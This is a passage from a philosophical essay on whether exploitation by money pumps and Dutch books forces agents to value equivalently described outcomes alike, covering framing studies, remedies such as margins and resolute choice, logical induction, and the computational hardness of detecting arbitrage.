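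McKenzie and colleagues have since collected some. In one experiment, participants rated how fatty or lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once when it was described as "15% fat", and 45% gave two different ratings. The researchers then showed them the two versions side by side, told them that only the wording differed, and let them revise their answers. Only 15% of participants changed anything, so at least two-thirds of those who had given different ratings kept them. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had done so gave an average of 6.4, and those who had not gave an average of 3.3. Everyone then read one argument for description invariance and one against it, and 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

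Frisch found a similar division over the disease problem in 1993. Among people who gave inconsistent answers, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same.

These results are in tension with the studies that Fisher cites, in which people mostly became consistent once they had considered both frames. McKenzie and colleagues warn that their results may depend on how they worded the arguments, and note that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results with a different approach. Participants also only rated beef and didn't buy it. Still, if the decision maker judges which outcomes are equivalent, no single list will hold for everyone, because many people who are shown two descriptions that entail each other say it is fine to respond to them differently.

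### Agamemnon's two preferences

Bermúdez makes the bolder claim that someone can know that two descriptions pick out the same outcome and still rationally have conflicting preferences about it. One of his examples, which Lau discusses, is the Greek king Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis or fail his ships and people. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his people, and prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

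Suppose a priest charges the king a fee each time the king changes his orders. The king has decided to abandon the expedition, but when the priest speaks of the will of Artemis, he pays to order the sacrifice. When the priest then speaks of murder, the king pays to cancel it. If each preference takes over whenever someone uses the matching words, the priest can repeat this until the treasury is empty. He doesn't need to convert anything, because the king already accepts that the sacrifice and the murder are the same act.

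Lau denies that Agamemnon has conflicting preferences of this kind. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea over an expensive, watery coffee, because the preference only holds other things being equal. Similarly, Agamemnon prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter if all else is equal, which it isn't. On Lau's account, once Agamemnon has taken everything into account, he has one preference about the act in front of him, however it is described, so the priest can collect at most one fee. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes, which people trade off against one another in the usual way. They allow that a frame can still change behaviour by changing how someone perceives one of those aspects.

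The king's own knowledge supports his critics. He knows that obeying the goddess and killing his daughter are one act, so he can describe it as both and compare it with failing his people. This description includes both considerations, so he doesn't have to choose between the priest's two versions, though he may still not reach an answer. McKenzie and colleagues treat Bermúdez's cases as unresolved conflicts between values, in which a person may have no overall ranking of the options and different descriptions may bring out different values. That seems more plausible than saying that the king rationally ranks the same act both above and below the alternative. But it is a different claim, because a king with no overall ranking doesn't value the act at two different amounts.

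### What a trader can swap for free

Broome's rule depends on what it is reasonable to care about, and Kahneman's depends on what the decision maker thinks is important. A trader can ignore both and treat two things as the same if he can turn one into the other, or use one to cover what he owes on the other, at no cost.

Suppose a woman values her grandmother's ring at 500 and an identical ring from a shop at 100. A dealer can buy as many shop rings as he likes for 100, but he can't turn one into her grandmother's, so he can't profit from the difference unless he lies to her. Now suppose a supporter of the challenger likes to own contracts with the challenger's name on them, and so pays 55 for "challenger wins" and sells "incumbent loses" for 45. A trader can take 10 from the supporter on every pair, as long as the contracts settle on the same terms, which identical wording alone wouldn't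 guarantee.

The woman and the supporter both care about a distinction that makes no difference to anyone else. The supporter loses money because anyone can write another contract, while the woman keeps hers because nobody can reproduce her ring's history. Whether they lose money doesn't depend on how much the distinction matters to them or how sensible it is. If the woman treasured the ring only because she had once worn it while winning a bet, its history would be just as hard to reproduce.

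So we can't find out which outcomes are the same by watching who gets exploited. We have to know that already before we can use the argument from exploitation to show that someone has given one outcome two different values. The losses show where an agent distinguishes between outcomes that other people can swap for free.

The supporter loses 10 in money on each pair, but may not be worse off. If owning the challenger's name is worth 10 to them, they have bought something they wanted. We can check this by offering both trades as a package, in which the supporter pays 10 for a "challenger wins" contract whose payout they have already promised to someone else. Accepting the package suggests that the supporter values the name, while refusing it means that they were losing money unintentionally and have a valuation gap. The check is imperfect because the package also has to be described, and an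 agent that is swayed by wording may also be swayed by that description.

Even an agent who really values a description can overpay for it. If the host can print a Cicero cover for 1, then paying the dealer 10 extra for one is a loss by the host's own standards, because the host could have had the same book and cover for 9 less. A host who realises this will pay up to 54 for the Tully and print the cover at home. The host's two prices are now 1 apart instead of 10, although the host likes Cicero's name as much as before. An observer who saw only the prices might conclude that the host had almost stopped caring about the cover.

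The supporter has no such shortcut if they enjoy the act of buying and holding the contracts. They are getting what they want for their 10, so the losses give them no reason to change. But they run out of money just as fast as someone who was merely confused.

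## Can an agent avoid exploitation without treating equivalent outcomes alike?

An agent that keeps losing money to an adversary has a reason to change something, but not necessarily its valuations. It could keep valuing "challenger wins" at 55 and "incumbent loses" at 45, and change how it trades instead. Proponents of the argument from exploitation expect the agent to learn from its losses to close the gap, so they need some reason to think that closing the gap is the only remedy, or at least the easiest.

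### A margin between buying and selling

Suppose the agent buys only at s or more below its valuation and sells only at s or more above it. The adversary can then charge at most 55 − s for "challenger wins" and must pay at least 45 + s for "incumbent loses", so the profit on each pair is

(55 − s) − (45 + s) = 10 − 2s.

The profit falls to zero at s = 5, although the valuation gap is still 10. The agent doesn't need to know that the contracts are equivalent, or even that anyone is trying to exploit it.

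The margin also makes the agent refuse some good trades. With a margin of 5, it turns away an honest seller who asks 52 for "challenger wins", even though it values the bet at 55 and would gain 3. Suppose honest sellers' prices are spread evenly between 45 and 65. The agent would accept every price below 55 without a margin, but only prices below 50 with one, so it makes half as many trades. The trades it refuses are the less valuable half, so it loses only a quarter of its total gain. The loss grows quickly as the gap widens. With a gap of 20, the agent needs a margin of 10 and stops buying from these sellers altogether.

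An agent that doesn't know which descriptions are equivalent also doesn't know how far apart its valuations of equivalent contracts can be. If it requires a margin of 5 on each trade but values two equivalent contracts at 70 and 40, an adversary can still make 20 on each pair by buying one from it at 45 and selling it the other at 65.

An agent with no exact valuation also has a natural reason to require a margin. It might value "challenger wins" at somewhere between 50 and 60, and so buy only below 50 and sell only above 60. Keeping what one has in such cases is called status quo maintenance. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) studies it alongside incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

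### Looking ahead

The other remedies depend more on what the agent knows. Suppose the book dealer pays the history student 46 for a volume with a Tully cover, then charges him 54 for the same volume with a Cicero cover. The student thinks Cicero and Tully were two men, so he believes he has exchanged a book worth 45 for one worth 55 at a cost of 8. His preferences are transitive, but he is wrong about what he owns.

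The reader, who knows that it is one book, has preferences that go in a circle:

- The reader prefers having 46 to having the Tully.
- Having sold the Tully for 46, the reader prefers paying 54 for the Cicero to having no book.
- But the reader prefers keeping the Tully to having the same book in a Cicero cover and 8 less.

So what philosophers say about cyclic preferences applies to the reader, but often not to the student.

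Suppose the dealer announces both offers in advance, so the reader can work backwards. After selling, the reader would buy the Cicero for 54, and would end up owning the same book with 8 less. The reader therefore doesn't sell. This reasoning, called backward induction, doesn't protect the student, because he also foresees owning a Cicero and having 8 less, but welcomes that outcome.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but he has designed another, the Upfront Money Pump, that works on people who look ahead. Applied to the book, it has three offers. The dealer describes them all at the start, and leaves as soon as the reader accepts one:

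1. Pay 1, and the dealer goes away.
2. Pay 8 for a Cicero cover on the book.
3. Sell the Tully for 46.

The reader would accept the third offer, because 46 is more than 45. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave the reader with 46 and no book. The reader would rather pay 8 and have the Cicero, since giving up the 46 and paying 8 is like paying 54 for something worth 55. So if the reader refuses the first offer, they will end up paying 8 for a new cover. They pay 1 instead, to keep a book that they could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. The dealer could have charged almost 8 rather than 1.

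Critics of backward induction object that it requires people to trust their own future rationality even after they have made a mistake. Gustafsson assumes only that people choose rationally, and expect to, at points they can reach without a mistake. This is enough because each choice that backward induction recommends in his scheme ends the dealings. If someone could reach the third offer without a mistake, they would accept it, and since they would have expected to, refusing the second offer would have been a mistake. So nobody can reach the third offer without a mistake, and similar reasoning shows that refusing the first offer is also a mistake.

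Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use the same weaker assumption against people who prefer known odds to unknown ones. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, while another contains them in unknown proportions. For each colour, a woman prefers a ticket on the first urn to one on the second. Someone draws a ball from each urn and offers to tell her whether the colours match. If they match, the two red tickets are certain to pay the same as each other, as are the two black tickets. If they don't match, red from the first urn pays exactly when black from the second does, and black from the first pays exactly when red from the second does. Elga and Gustafsson prove that at least one of her two preferences will be gone whichever answer she hears. While she still has that preference, she will pay a small fee to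 keep her ticket and not be told. She could have kept it for free by hearing the answer and declining to swap.

Their argument is about ambiguity, and the woman's preference changes because she learns something. But we can adapt the argument to an agent whose preference changes because of wording alone. Suppose Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice as murder and wants to abandon the expedition, but knows that he will order the sacrifice once the priest describes it as the will of Artemis. If he can't trust himself to refuse tomorrow, he will pay the priest today to stay at home.

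In all these cases the agent knows the offers in advance, as Gustafsson requires. But a real dealer has no reason to announce a scheme that works only on people who don't know about it.

### Pricing the whole position

An agent can also take into account what it already holds. Armendt discusses an agent whose price for a new bet is the amount that the bet would add to the value of its whole position:

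price of the new bet = V(position with the bet) − V(position without it).

He is answering Frederic Schick, who argued in 1986 that people need not value a set of bets at the sum of the bets' separate prices.

Suppose the election agent has bought "challenger wins" for 55 and prices its next trade this way. If it recognises that the payouts cancel, it will demand 55 for "incumbent loses", not 45, because selling that contract would turn a position worth 55 into one worth nothing. If it sells "incumbent loses" first, for 45, it will then pay no more than 45 for "challenger wins". Either way the adversary gains nothing, although the agent still quotes 55 and 45 whenever it starts with no contracts. To trade this way, the agent has to keep track of every open contract and recalculate its prices after each trade.

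The formula doesn't help an agent that fails to see that the contracts cancel. The agent values the combined position at 55 − 45 = 10, pays 10 for it and thinks it has broken even. Schick's defence lets an agent value a whole differently from the sum of its parts, but the agent must still give each whole the same value under every description. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, also separate the ban on sure losses from the rule about adding up prices. They restate the ban as a condition on preferences at a single moment, without a bookmaker or a sequence of offers, and show that it can be modified to fit valuations that aren't additive.

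Armendt replies that someone who values two bets together at less than the sum of their prices, because losing both would be especially bad, should also object to doubling the stake on one bet. He admits that this reply doesn't cover people who value a combination at more than the sum of its parts, like the agent betting on the Green and the Liberal, but he finds it harder to think of plausible reasons for doing that.

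This way of pricing doesn't protect the reader. After selling the Tully, the reader has no book, so the Cicero would add 55 to the value of their position, whatever they owned that morning. To avoid paying 54 for it, they would have to let something from before the sale affect their choice.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means following a plan even when one would choose differently without it. The reader could plan to finish with the book and no less money than they started with, then refuse all three of the dealer's offers, including the one at 46, which they would prefer to accept.

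Gustafsson rejects all six versions of this approach that he distinguishes. If the reader refuses the 46 while still preferring, all things considered, to accept it, he thinks the refusal is irrational. If making the plan changes the reader's preferences, he takes that as a sign that something was wrong with the old ones. If making the plan leaves the reader unable to accept, the reader has used an option that wasn't part of the original problem, and Gustafsson can add a cost to that option until it isn't worth taking. In two other versions, the reader cares about keeping to the plan, but Gustafsson sees no more reason to care about an old plan for its own sake than about money already spent. The last version tells people to follow a plan unless they prefer not to, so it doesn't help the reader, who prefers not to.

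Even if Gustafsson is right every time, his arguments are mostly about rationality, and a reader who irrationally refuses the 46 still has the book and all their money. Binding oneself may be an extra option in his decision problems, but people can often do it in practice, for instance by telling a broker not to sell below 55. His point about changed preferences matters more, because if the reader avoids losses by coming to price the book the same in either cover, the remedy is description invariance.

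The student could follow a plan as faithfully as anyone, but he has no reason to make one that rules out trades he considers profitable.

### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, suggests a rule based on memory. Thornley disputes the claim, common in writing about AI safety, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because otherwise they would sometimes choose something worse than they could have had. Thornley argues that no theorem establishes this, and that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses.

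Suppose a man can't rank a Fabergé egg against his wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. If he were indifferent between the egg and the album, he would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Since he can't rank them, he might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, likewise holds that trades between options an agent can't rank may lead it to an inferior outcome, while trades between options it is indifferent about never do.

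Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has turned down an option never chooses anything it likes less than that option. The man turned down the egg and the dollar, so he can't now take the egg alone, and he keeps the album. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it uses backward induction. Such an agent won't give up an option to reach a choice where everything is worse than that option, so the rule always leaves it at least one option. It also can't prefer a forbidden option to a permitted one. A forbidden option is worse than something the agent turned down, so by transitivity anything it likes even less is also forbidden.

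Gustafsson would object that an option is a sunk cost once it is gone, so it shouldn't affect what the man does next. As with plans, that is a reason to call the rule irrational, but the man still keeps his dollar by following it.

The rule doesn't stop the student from buying the Cicero, because he values a Cicero and 8 less at 47, which is more than the Tully he gave up. It stops the reader, who knows that the purchase would leave them with the same book and 8 less. But the reader wants to buy the Cicero at 54, so here the rule does override a preference. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case because the reader's preferences are cyclic.

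The rule suits a different customer, who knows the Tully and the Cicero are the same book but has no settled price for it. She finds any sum between 45 and 55 neither better nor worse than having the book, and the name on the cover sways her decision. Without the rule, she might sell the Tully for 46 and buy the Cicero for 54. With the rule, once she has sold for 46, she will pay at most 46 to get the book back. The framing effect remains, because the cover can still affect whether she sells in the first place, but the dealer can't profit from it and she never acts against a preference. McKenzie and colleagues describe Agamemnon as a man who may have no overall ranking of his options, which would make him an agent of this kind.

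### Refusing to deal

An agent that can't recognise equivalent descriptions may still recognise the people who exploit them. It could refuse to both buy from and sell to the same person, which would stop a lone adversary from completing a pair of election contracts. But two adversaries could get around this if one sold to the agent, the other bought from it, and they shared the 10. The agent could refuse to trade with strangers, but then it would lose its most valuable honest trades as well as the marginal ones.

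An agent that never meets a dealer loses nothing to one, but Gustafsson holds that avoiding dealers doesn't make the agent's preferences any more rational. He thinks preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in any possible situation, however unlikely, because otherwise being rational would partly be a matter of luck.

### What invariance has to compete with

| Remedy | Must the agent recognise the equivalence? | Main cost or weakness |
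|---|---|---|
| Valuing both descriptions equally | Yes | Finding out which descriptions match |
| Margin | No | Refusing trades with small gains |
| Looking ahead | Yes | Needs advance knowledge of the offers, and fails against an upfront fee |
| Pricing the whole position | Yes | Tracking every open contract, with no help after a sale |
| Sticking to a plan | Yes | Sometimes acting against a preference |
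| Remembering refusals | Yes | Keeping a record, and sometimes acting against a preference |
| Refusing to deal | No | Losing honest trades, including the best ones |

Exploitation therefore selects against exploitable agents, but an agent can avoid being exploited without treating equivalent outcomes alike. So the argument's conclusion does not follow, even if adversaries find every gap and every loss has consequences.

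Treating equivalent outcomes alike may still be the easiest way to avoid exploitation for an agent that recognises the equivalence. It could quote one price for both outcomes, without losing trades or having to keep records. It has a reason to use another method if its valuations are hard to change, as they seemed to be for the people who kept two ratings for the same beef, or if it has no settled valuation.

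An agent that doesn't recognise that two outcomes are equivalent can't deliberately close the gap in how it values them, so it can protect itself only by trading less. Someone who sells a book once in ten years loses little by insisting on a wide margin, but a dealer who relies on many small gains would lose most of their business.

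## Which inconsistencies can an adversary detect?

An adversary also has to recognise that two descriptions are equivalent. Otherwise it can't tell inconsistent prices for one thing from fair prices for two different things. The book dealer could have learned from an encyclopedia that Cicero and Tully are the same person, but other equivalences take a lot of calculation to find.

### Why equivalence can be hard to see

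Suppose people bet on which of the fifty US states the Democrat will win in a presidential election. One contract pays 100 if the Democrat wins California and at least one of Nevada and New Mexico. Another pays 100 if the Democrat wins both California and Nevada, or both California and New Mexico. The two contracts always pay the same amount, as anyone can confirm by listing the eight ways the three states could vote.

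The list of joint outcomes doubles with each added event. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 joint outcomes, and fifty have more than 10^15. A computer that checked a billion outcomes a second would need thirteen days for fifty events and thirty-six years for sixty. Shortcuts often exist, such as the rule of logic that turns one of the contracts above into the other, but every known method takes exponentially long on some pairs of contracts.

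No method, however long it runs, can tell for every pair of computer programs whether the two always give the same output. For any program P, we can write one program that prints 0 whatever number it is given, and another that runs P for that number of steps, then prints 1 if P has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. These two programs always agree if and only if P never stops, so a method that could compare every pair could also tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Provable equivalence between mathematical statements has the same limit. A statement is provably equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2" exactly when it is provable, and no algorithm can decide that for every statement of arithmetic.

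These results don't protect an agent much. An adversary can make money from a single pair it happens to recognise, so it doesn't need a method that works on every pair. Contracts also have to settle by some date, which usually limits them to facts that people can check by then.

### Ignorance and inconsistency

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are Venus. Suppose a woman who doesn't know this pays 30 for a contract that returns 100 if a space probe lands on Hesperus within ten years, and sells the same contract on Phosphorus for 20. A bookie who knows that both are Venus and takes the other side of both trades makes 10 whatever happens. She could not have avoided the loss by thinking harder, because astronomers had to discover by observation that the two stars were one planet.

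A Dutch bookie is usually allowed to know no more than the agent, and this rule excludes such cases. In one strict version, the bookie sees only a list of the agent's degrees of belief. As far as he knows, a probe might land on Hesperus and not on Phosphorus, which would leave him 90 worse off. He therefore cannot be sure of a profit.

The rule excludes knowledge of astronomy but allows any amount of logical reasoning. A bookie who sees only the list of beliefs still has to work out which ones conflict, and that could take longer than the agent has had to think. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a known program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Someone who hasn't run the program needs more time to find the answer but doesn't need more observations. Yet the laws of probability require people to be at least as confident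 of a claim's consequences as of the claim itself, so anyone certain of the basic facts of arithmetic must also be certain whether the digit is even.

As Garrabrant and colleagues report, the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent if the bookie knows a single logical fact that the agent doesn't. To be safe, the agent would have to be logically omniscient, which no real agent could be, because it would have to know every consequence of what it knows.

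These differences matter when judging rationality. The Hesperus bettor made no mistake, while someone who knowingly quotes two prices for one contract arguably did. Someone who hasn't computed a digit of π seems no more to blame than the Hesperus bettor, although they could have worked it out by thinking alone. But an agent loses the money whether or not it is to blame, so the differences affect the pressure on it only by changing how many people could exploit it. More people can exploit the agent that knowingly quotes two prices, because they only have to compare the prices, whereas exploiting the agent that hasn't computed the digit requires having computed it.

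### A market in mathematical statements

No agent can be safe from a bookie with unlimited logical ability, so Garrabrant and colleagues ask for safety from bookies with limited time to compute. They treat the agent's beliefs as prices that it posts each day. On day n, the agent posts a price P_n(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent buys and sells shares at its posted prices. A separate process publishes a growing list of theorems.

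A trader is a rule that places orders each day based on all the prices so far, including that day's. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, the agent could not set a safe price for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would buy the sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

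A trader's profit is the value of its cash and shares under a labelling of the sentences as true or false. Each labelling that fits the theorems published so far and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not" gives one such value. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. An agent that no efficient trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it a logical inductor.

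"Logical Induction" describes a trader that compares φ with "it is not the case that not φ", which makes the same claim. The trader buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price difference. If the agent always priced the two at 55 and 45 cents, the trader would buy and sell a tenth of a share each day and earn one cent without risk. Its profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep this gap forever. But the criterion still allows a trader to take a million dollars from a logical inductor, provided that the trader's total winnings have some limit.

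Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion. Each day, the algorithm adds more of the possible traders, combines their orders, and looks for prices at which there would be nothing left to buy or sell.

### What happens to equivalent sentences

They also prove that the price of each sentence approaches a limit, P∞(φ), and that these limits obey the laws of probability. It follows that if φ and ψ are provably equivalent,

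P∞(φ) = P∞(ψ).

This holds for every provably equivalent pair, but it doesn't tell us when the prices will meet.

Another of their theorems does say something about timing. Suppose an efficient procedure writes out a group of sentences for each n, and in each group exactly one sentence is provably true (it need not be possible to prove which). Then the total price of group n on day n approaches $1 as n grows. To apply this to equivalence, suppose an efficient procedure lists pairs φ_n and ψ_n that are provably equivalent. Exactly one of φ_n and not-ψ_n is true, and so is exactly one of ψ_n and not-ψ_n. Therefore

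P_n(φ_n) + P_n(not-ψ_n) → 1

P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(not-ψ_n) → 1

and subtracting gives

P_n(φ_n) − P_n(ψ_n) → 0.

The proofs can be far too long for anyone to have found them by day n. A trader can exploit the gap first and wait for the proof to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had a proof.

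However, the theorem sets no limit on how large n must be before the prices are close. If someone changed all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, it would still be a logical inductor. So the criterion does not limit the gap between two particular prices over any finite period.

No algorithm can calculate, for every sentence, how long its price takes to get within a given distance of its limit. The price of a provable sentence approaches $1, while the price of an unprovable one approaches a lower limit, so we could use such an algorithm to decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do for arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computing a reasoner needs for a particular task.

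The theorem about timing also covers only pairs that an efficient procedure can list. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss digits of π whose positions are given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could calculate most of the digits. Arithmetic determines whether the nth of these digits is a 7, so a share in the claim that it is a 7 is equivalent either to a certain dollar or to nothing. But if no efficient method predicts these digits, a logical inductor's price for the share on day n will approach 10 cents as n grows, which leaves a valuation gap of about 10 or 90 cents. The agent may keep opening such gaps, because no efficient trader can tell which shares to buy and which to sell.

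### From prices to choices

A logical inductor sets prices, but it doesn't choose actions or which questions to consider. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) extend the approach to decisions. Roughly, they require an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that yield the high rewards they predict. Like logical induction, their theory doesn't assume logical omniscience. They say that assumption leads to contradictions when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent, as when other players predict what it will do.

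We can apply their requirement to the reader who repeatedly loses 10 to the book dealer. "Refuse both offers" is a simple hypothesis, and a promise that it leaves the reader 10 better off each time would be accurate. An agent that met the requirement would have to keep testing this hypothesis, so it should eventually stop losing to the dealer. It could do so without changing how it values the book under either name, since the requirement concerns the rewards it gets from its choices. As with logical induction, there is no limit on how long this could take, because the agent only has to test the hypothesis infinitely often.

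### Finding arbitrage among logical bets

Computer scientists have also studied how long it takes to find arbitrage in a fixed set of orders. In *Betting Boolean-Style* (2003), Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues consider a market where people can bet on any logical combination of yes-or-no events. An auctioneer looks for orders it can accept with no risk of losing money, as an adversary would.

One of their examples, with election events filled in, has three orders: an offer to sell "the challenger wins and turnout is high" for 20, an offer to sell "the challenger wins and turnout is not high" for 10, and an offer to buy "the challenger wins" for 40. An adversary can buy the two narrower contracts for 30, sell the broad one for 40 and keep 10.

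Fortnow and colleagues show that how hard it is to find such a match depends on the number of events and on whether the adversary can fill part of an order. If the number of events grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem, the adversary can list every joint outcome.

| Events | Orders can be part-filled | Orders are all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Solvable in polynomial time | NP-complete |
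| Many | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Computer scientists count polynomial-time problems as feasible, and they believe that NP-complete, co-NP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. If the problem is NP-complete, an adversary that happens to guess a match can quickly confirm it. If the problem is co-NP-complete, a lucky guess can quickly show that there is no match. Fortnow and colleagues write that with a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem "you can't even tell if you've been lucky".

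The proof for many events and part-filled orders shows that recognising equivalence is enough to make the problem hard. Suppose an agent offers 50 for a contract that pays 100 if a complicated formula is true. An adversary can sell this contract without risking a loss exactly when no combination of events makes the formula true, so that the contract is equivalent to one that never pays. Finding out whether any combination makes a formula true is NP-complete.

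To answer the objection that no sensible buyer would pay 50 for a worthless contract, Fortnow and colleagues use a pair of contracts. Each could pay out on its own, but both could pay out together only if some combination of events makes the formula true. If no combination does, a buyer who pays 50 for each has spent 100 and can get back at most 100.

These results concern the worst case. Fortnow and colleagues note that most sets of orders may be easy to match, and that commercial software for an even harder problem, calculating probabilities in networks of related events, works reasonably well. An adversary can also choose which orders to examine and ignore the hard ones.

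How hard an inconsistency is to detect depends on which bets people can make, as well as on the number of possible outcomes. *Betting on Permutations* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) studies bets on the finishing order of a race. Ten horses can finish in more than 3.6 million orders. Yet if bets can be partly accepted, inconsistencies can be detected in polynomial time when people bet that a horse will finish in one of several named positions, or that one of several named horses will finish in a given position. Detection is NP-hard when they bet that one horse will beat another.

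Bets on which of two horses will finish ahead can conflict. Suppose an agent pays 70 for each of three contracts, on A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, and each contract pays 100 if it wins. At most two can win, so the agent spends 210 and gets back no more than 200. This is easy to spot with three horses. With a hundred horses and thousands of bets, the losing loops may be long and overlapping, and the adversary has to find a set of bets that loses money in every finishing order.

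### Contracts designed to hide the answer

An adversary that writes the contracts may not have to search. Suppose it multiplies two enormous primes and publishes the product, then offers a contract that pays 100 if the smaller prime ends in 7. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a buyer might pay 25. But the adversary already knows whether the contract is worth 100 or nothing, and can choose to sell it only when it is worth nothing. The product determines the answer, but no known method would let a buyer with an ordinary computer work it out in a reasonable time.

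Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, find a similar problem with financial derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on other assets such as mortgages. They show that, once we account for limits on computation, derivatives can worsen the harm that arises when sellers know more than buyers. Economists have traditionally argued that derivatives reduce this harm, because a seller can pool many mortgages and sell the part of the income that depends least on private knowledge about them, while keeping the rest.

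A seller who knows which mortgages are bad can put a disproportionate number of them into some of its derivatives. Buyers may not detect this even if they have correct beliefs about how likely the mortgages are to default, because checking for it takes too much computation. According to the abstract of a 2010 talk with the same title, pricing these derivatives is at least as hard as the densest subgraph problem, finding the most tightly connected part of a network. Here, the network links derivatives to the mortgages in them, and the seller's tampering creates an unusually dense cluster of links.

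This buyer puts one price on two different outcomes, an honest product and a tampered one, which is the opposite of the mistake made by an agent with a valuation gap. So the derivatives result isn't evidence that buyers violate description invariance, but it shows that disclosure may not protect someone who can't do the necessary computation. The same could be true of an agent that has read two equivalent contracts in full.

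### Computing power on each side

Suppose an agent and an adversary both check for equivalence by going through every joint outcome. The agent can handle up to 50 events, and the adversary has about a thousand times as much computing power. Each additional event doubles the work, so the adversary can handle up to 60. The adversary can profit from gaps in contracts on 51 to 60 events. The agent can find the gaps in smaller contracts itself, and neither side can find the gaps in larger ones.

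If both sides get computers a thousand times faster, the adversary's opportunities move to contracts on 61 to 70 events. The agent can now find the gaps that used to lose it money, but the adversary can exploit other gaps that used to be safe. More computing power therefore reduces the pressure on the agent only if the agent gains more of it than its adversaries do and uses some of it to check its own prices. A very capable agent might find its flaws before anyone else does.

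Logical induction also depends on the relative power of the agent and the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders partly for mathematical convenience. If the agent had to resist only faster, simpler traders, it could do less computing, but it would also learn fewer patterns. To resist all polynomial-time traders, their algorithm has to keep adding traders to its calculations, so it eventually does the computation of any particular trader as well as its own.

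Real adversaries can identify equivalent contracts without checking every outcome, by using rules of logic, writing the contracts themselves, or asking a language model whether two contracts match. They also don't need to be certain, although mistakes can be expensive. An adversary that buys one contract at 45 and sells another at 55 makes 10 if the two are equivalent. If they aren't, it could lose 90, because the contract it sold might pay 100 while the one it bought pays nothing. If every mistake lost 90, the adversary would have to be right more than nine times in ten to make money.

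## Does arbitrage make equivalent claims trade at equal prices?

An adversary that knows two claims are equivalent should be able to profit from any difference in their prices, and economists expect such trading to eliminate the difference. Under the law of one price, equivalent claims must sell at the same price where arbitrage is possible. In *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) propose it as the second law of economics, after supply and demand, then describe a series of companies whose shares violated it.

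The argument from exploitation is most likely to hold in financial markets, where many well-paid people spend all day looking for price gaps between equivalent claims and can usually trade cheaply in both directions. If gaps last for years even there, adversaries are unlikely to close them everywhere else.

### How trading closes a gap

If an ounce of gold costs more in Zurich than in London, traders can buy it in London, ship it and sell it in Zurich. This raises the London price and lowers the Zurich price until the difference no longer covers the cost of shipping. A trader who can't turn one thing into the other may be able to wait instead. Someone who buys "incumbent loses" for 45 and sells "challenger wins" for 55 can hold both positions until after the election, when the payouts cancel.

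Arbitrage can keep prices equal even if many investors are confused. Lamont and Thaler imagine investors who think a company's odd-numbered shares are better than its even-numbered ones. Traders who knew the shares were equivalent would sell these investors odd-numbered shares and buy even-numbered ones. This would keep the two prices equal as long as those traders had enough money.

Aspirin is different. Suppose Bayer aspirin and a shop's own brand are identical, but Bayer costs twice as much because some buyers wrongly think it is better. Nobody can legally put the shop's aspirin in Bayer bottles. There is also no practical way to sell Bayer short, which would mean borrowing bottles, selling them, and buying replacements later at a lower price, and no date by which buyers are sure to have noticed their mistake. Lamont and Thaler conclude that the law of one price can fail badly for consumer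 goods. They cite a 1985 article by Russell and Thaler, *The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets*, which discusses when markets eliminate the effects of irrationality. Judging from the aspirin example, rational traders can correct a price only if they can turn the cheaper product into the expensive one, or can sell the expensive one short and count on the prices converging before they have to abandon the trade.

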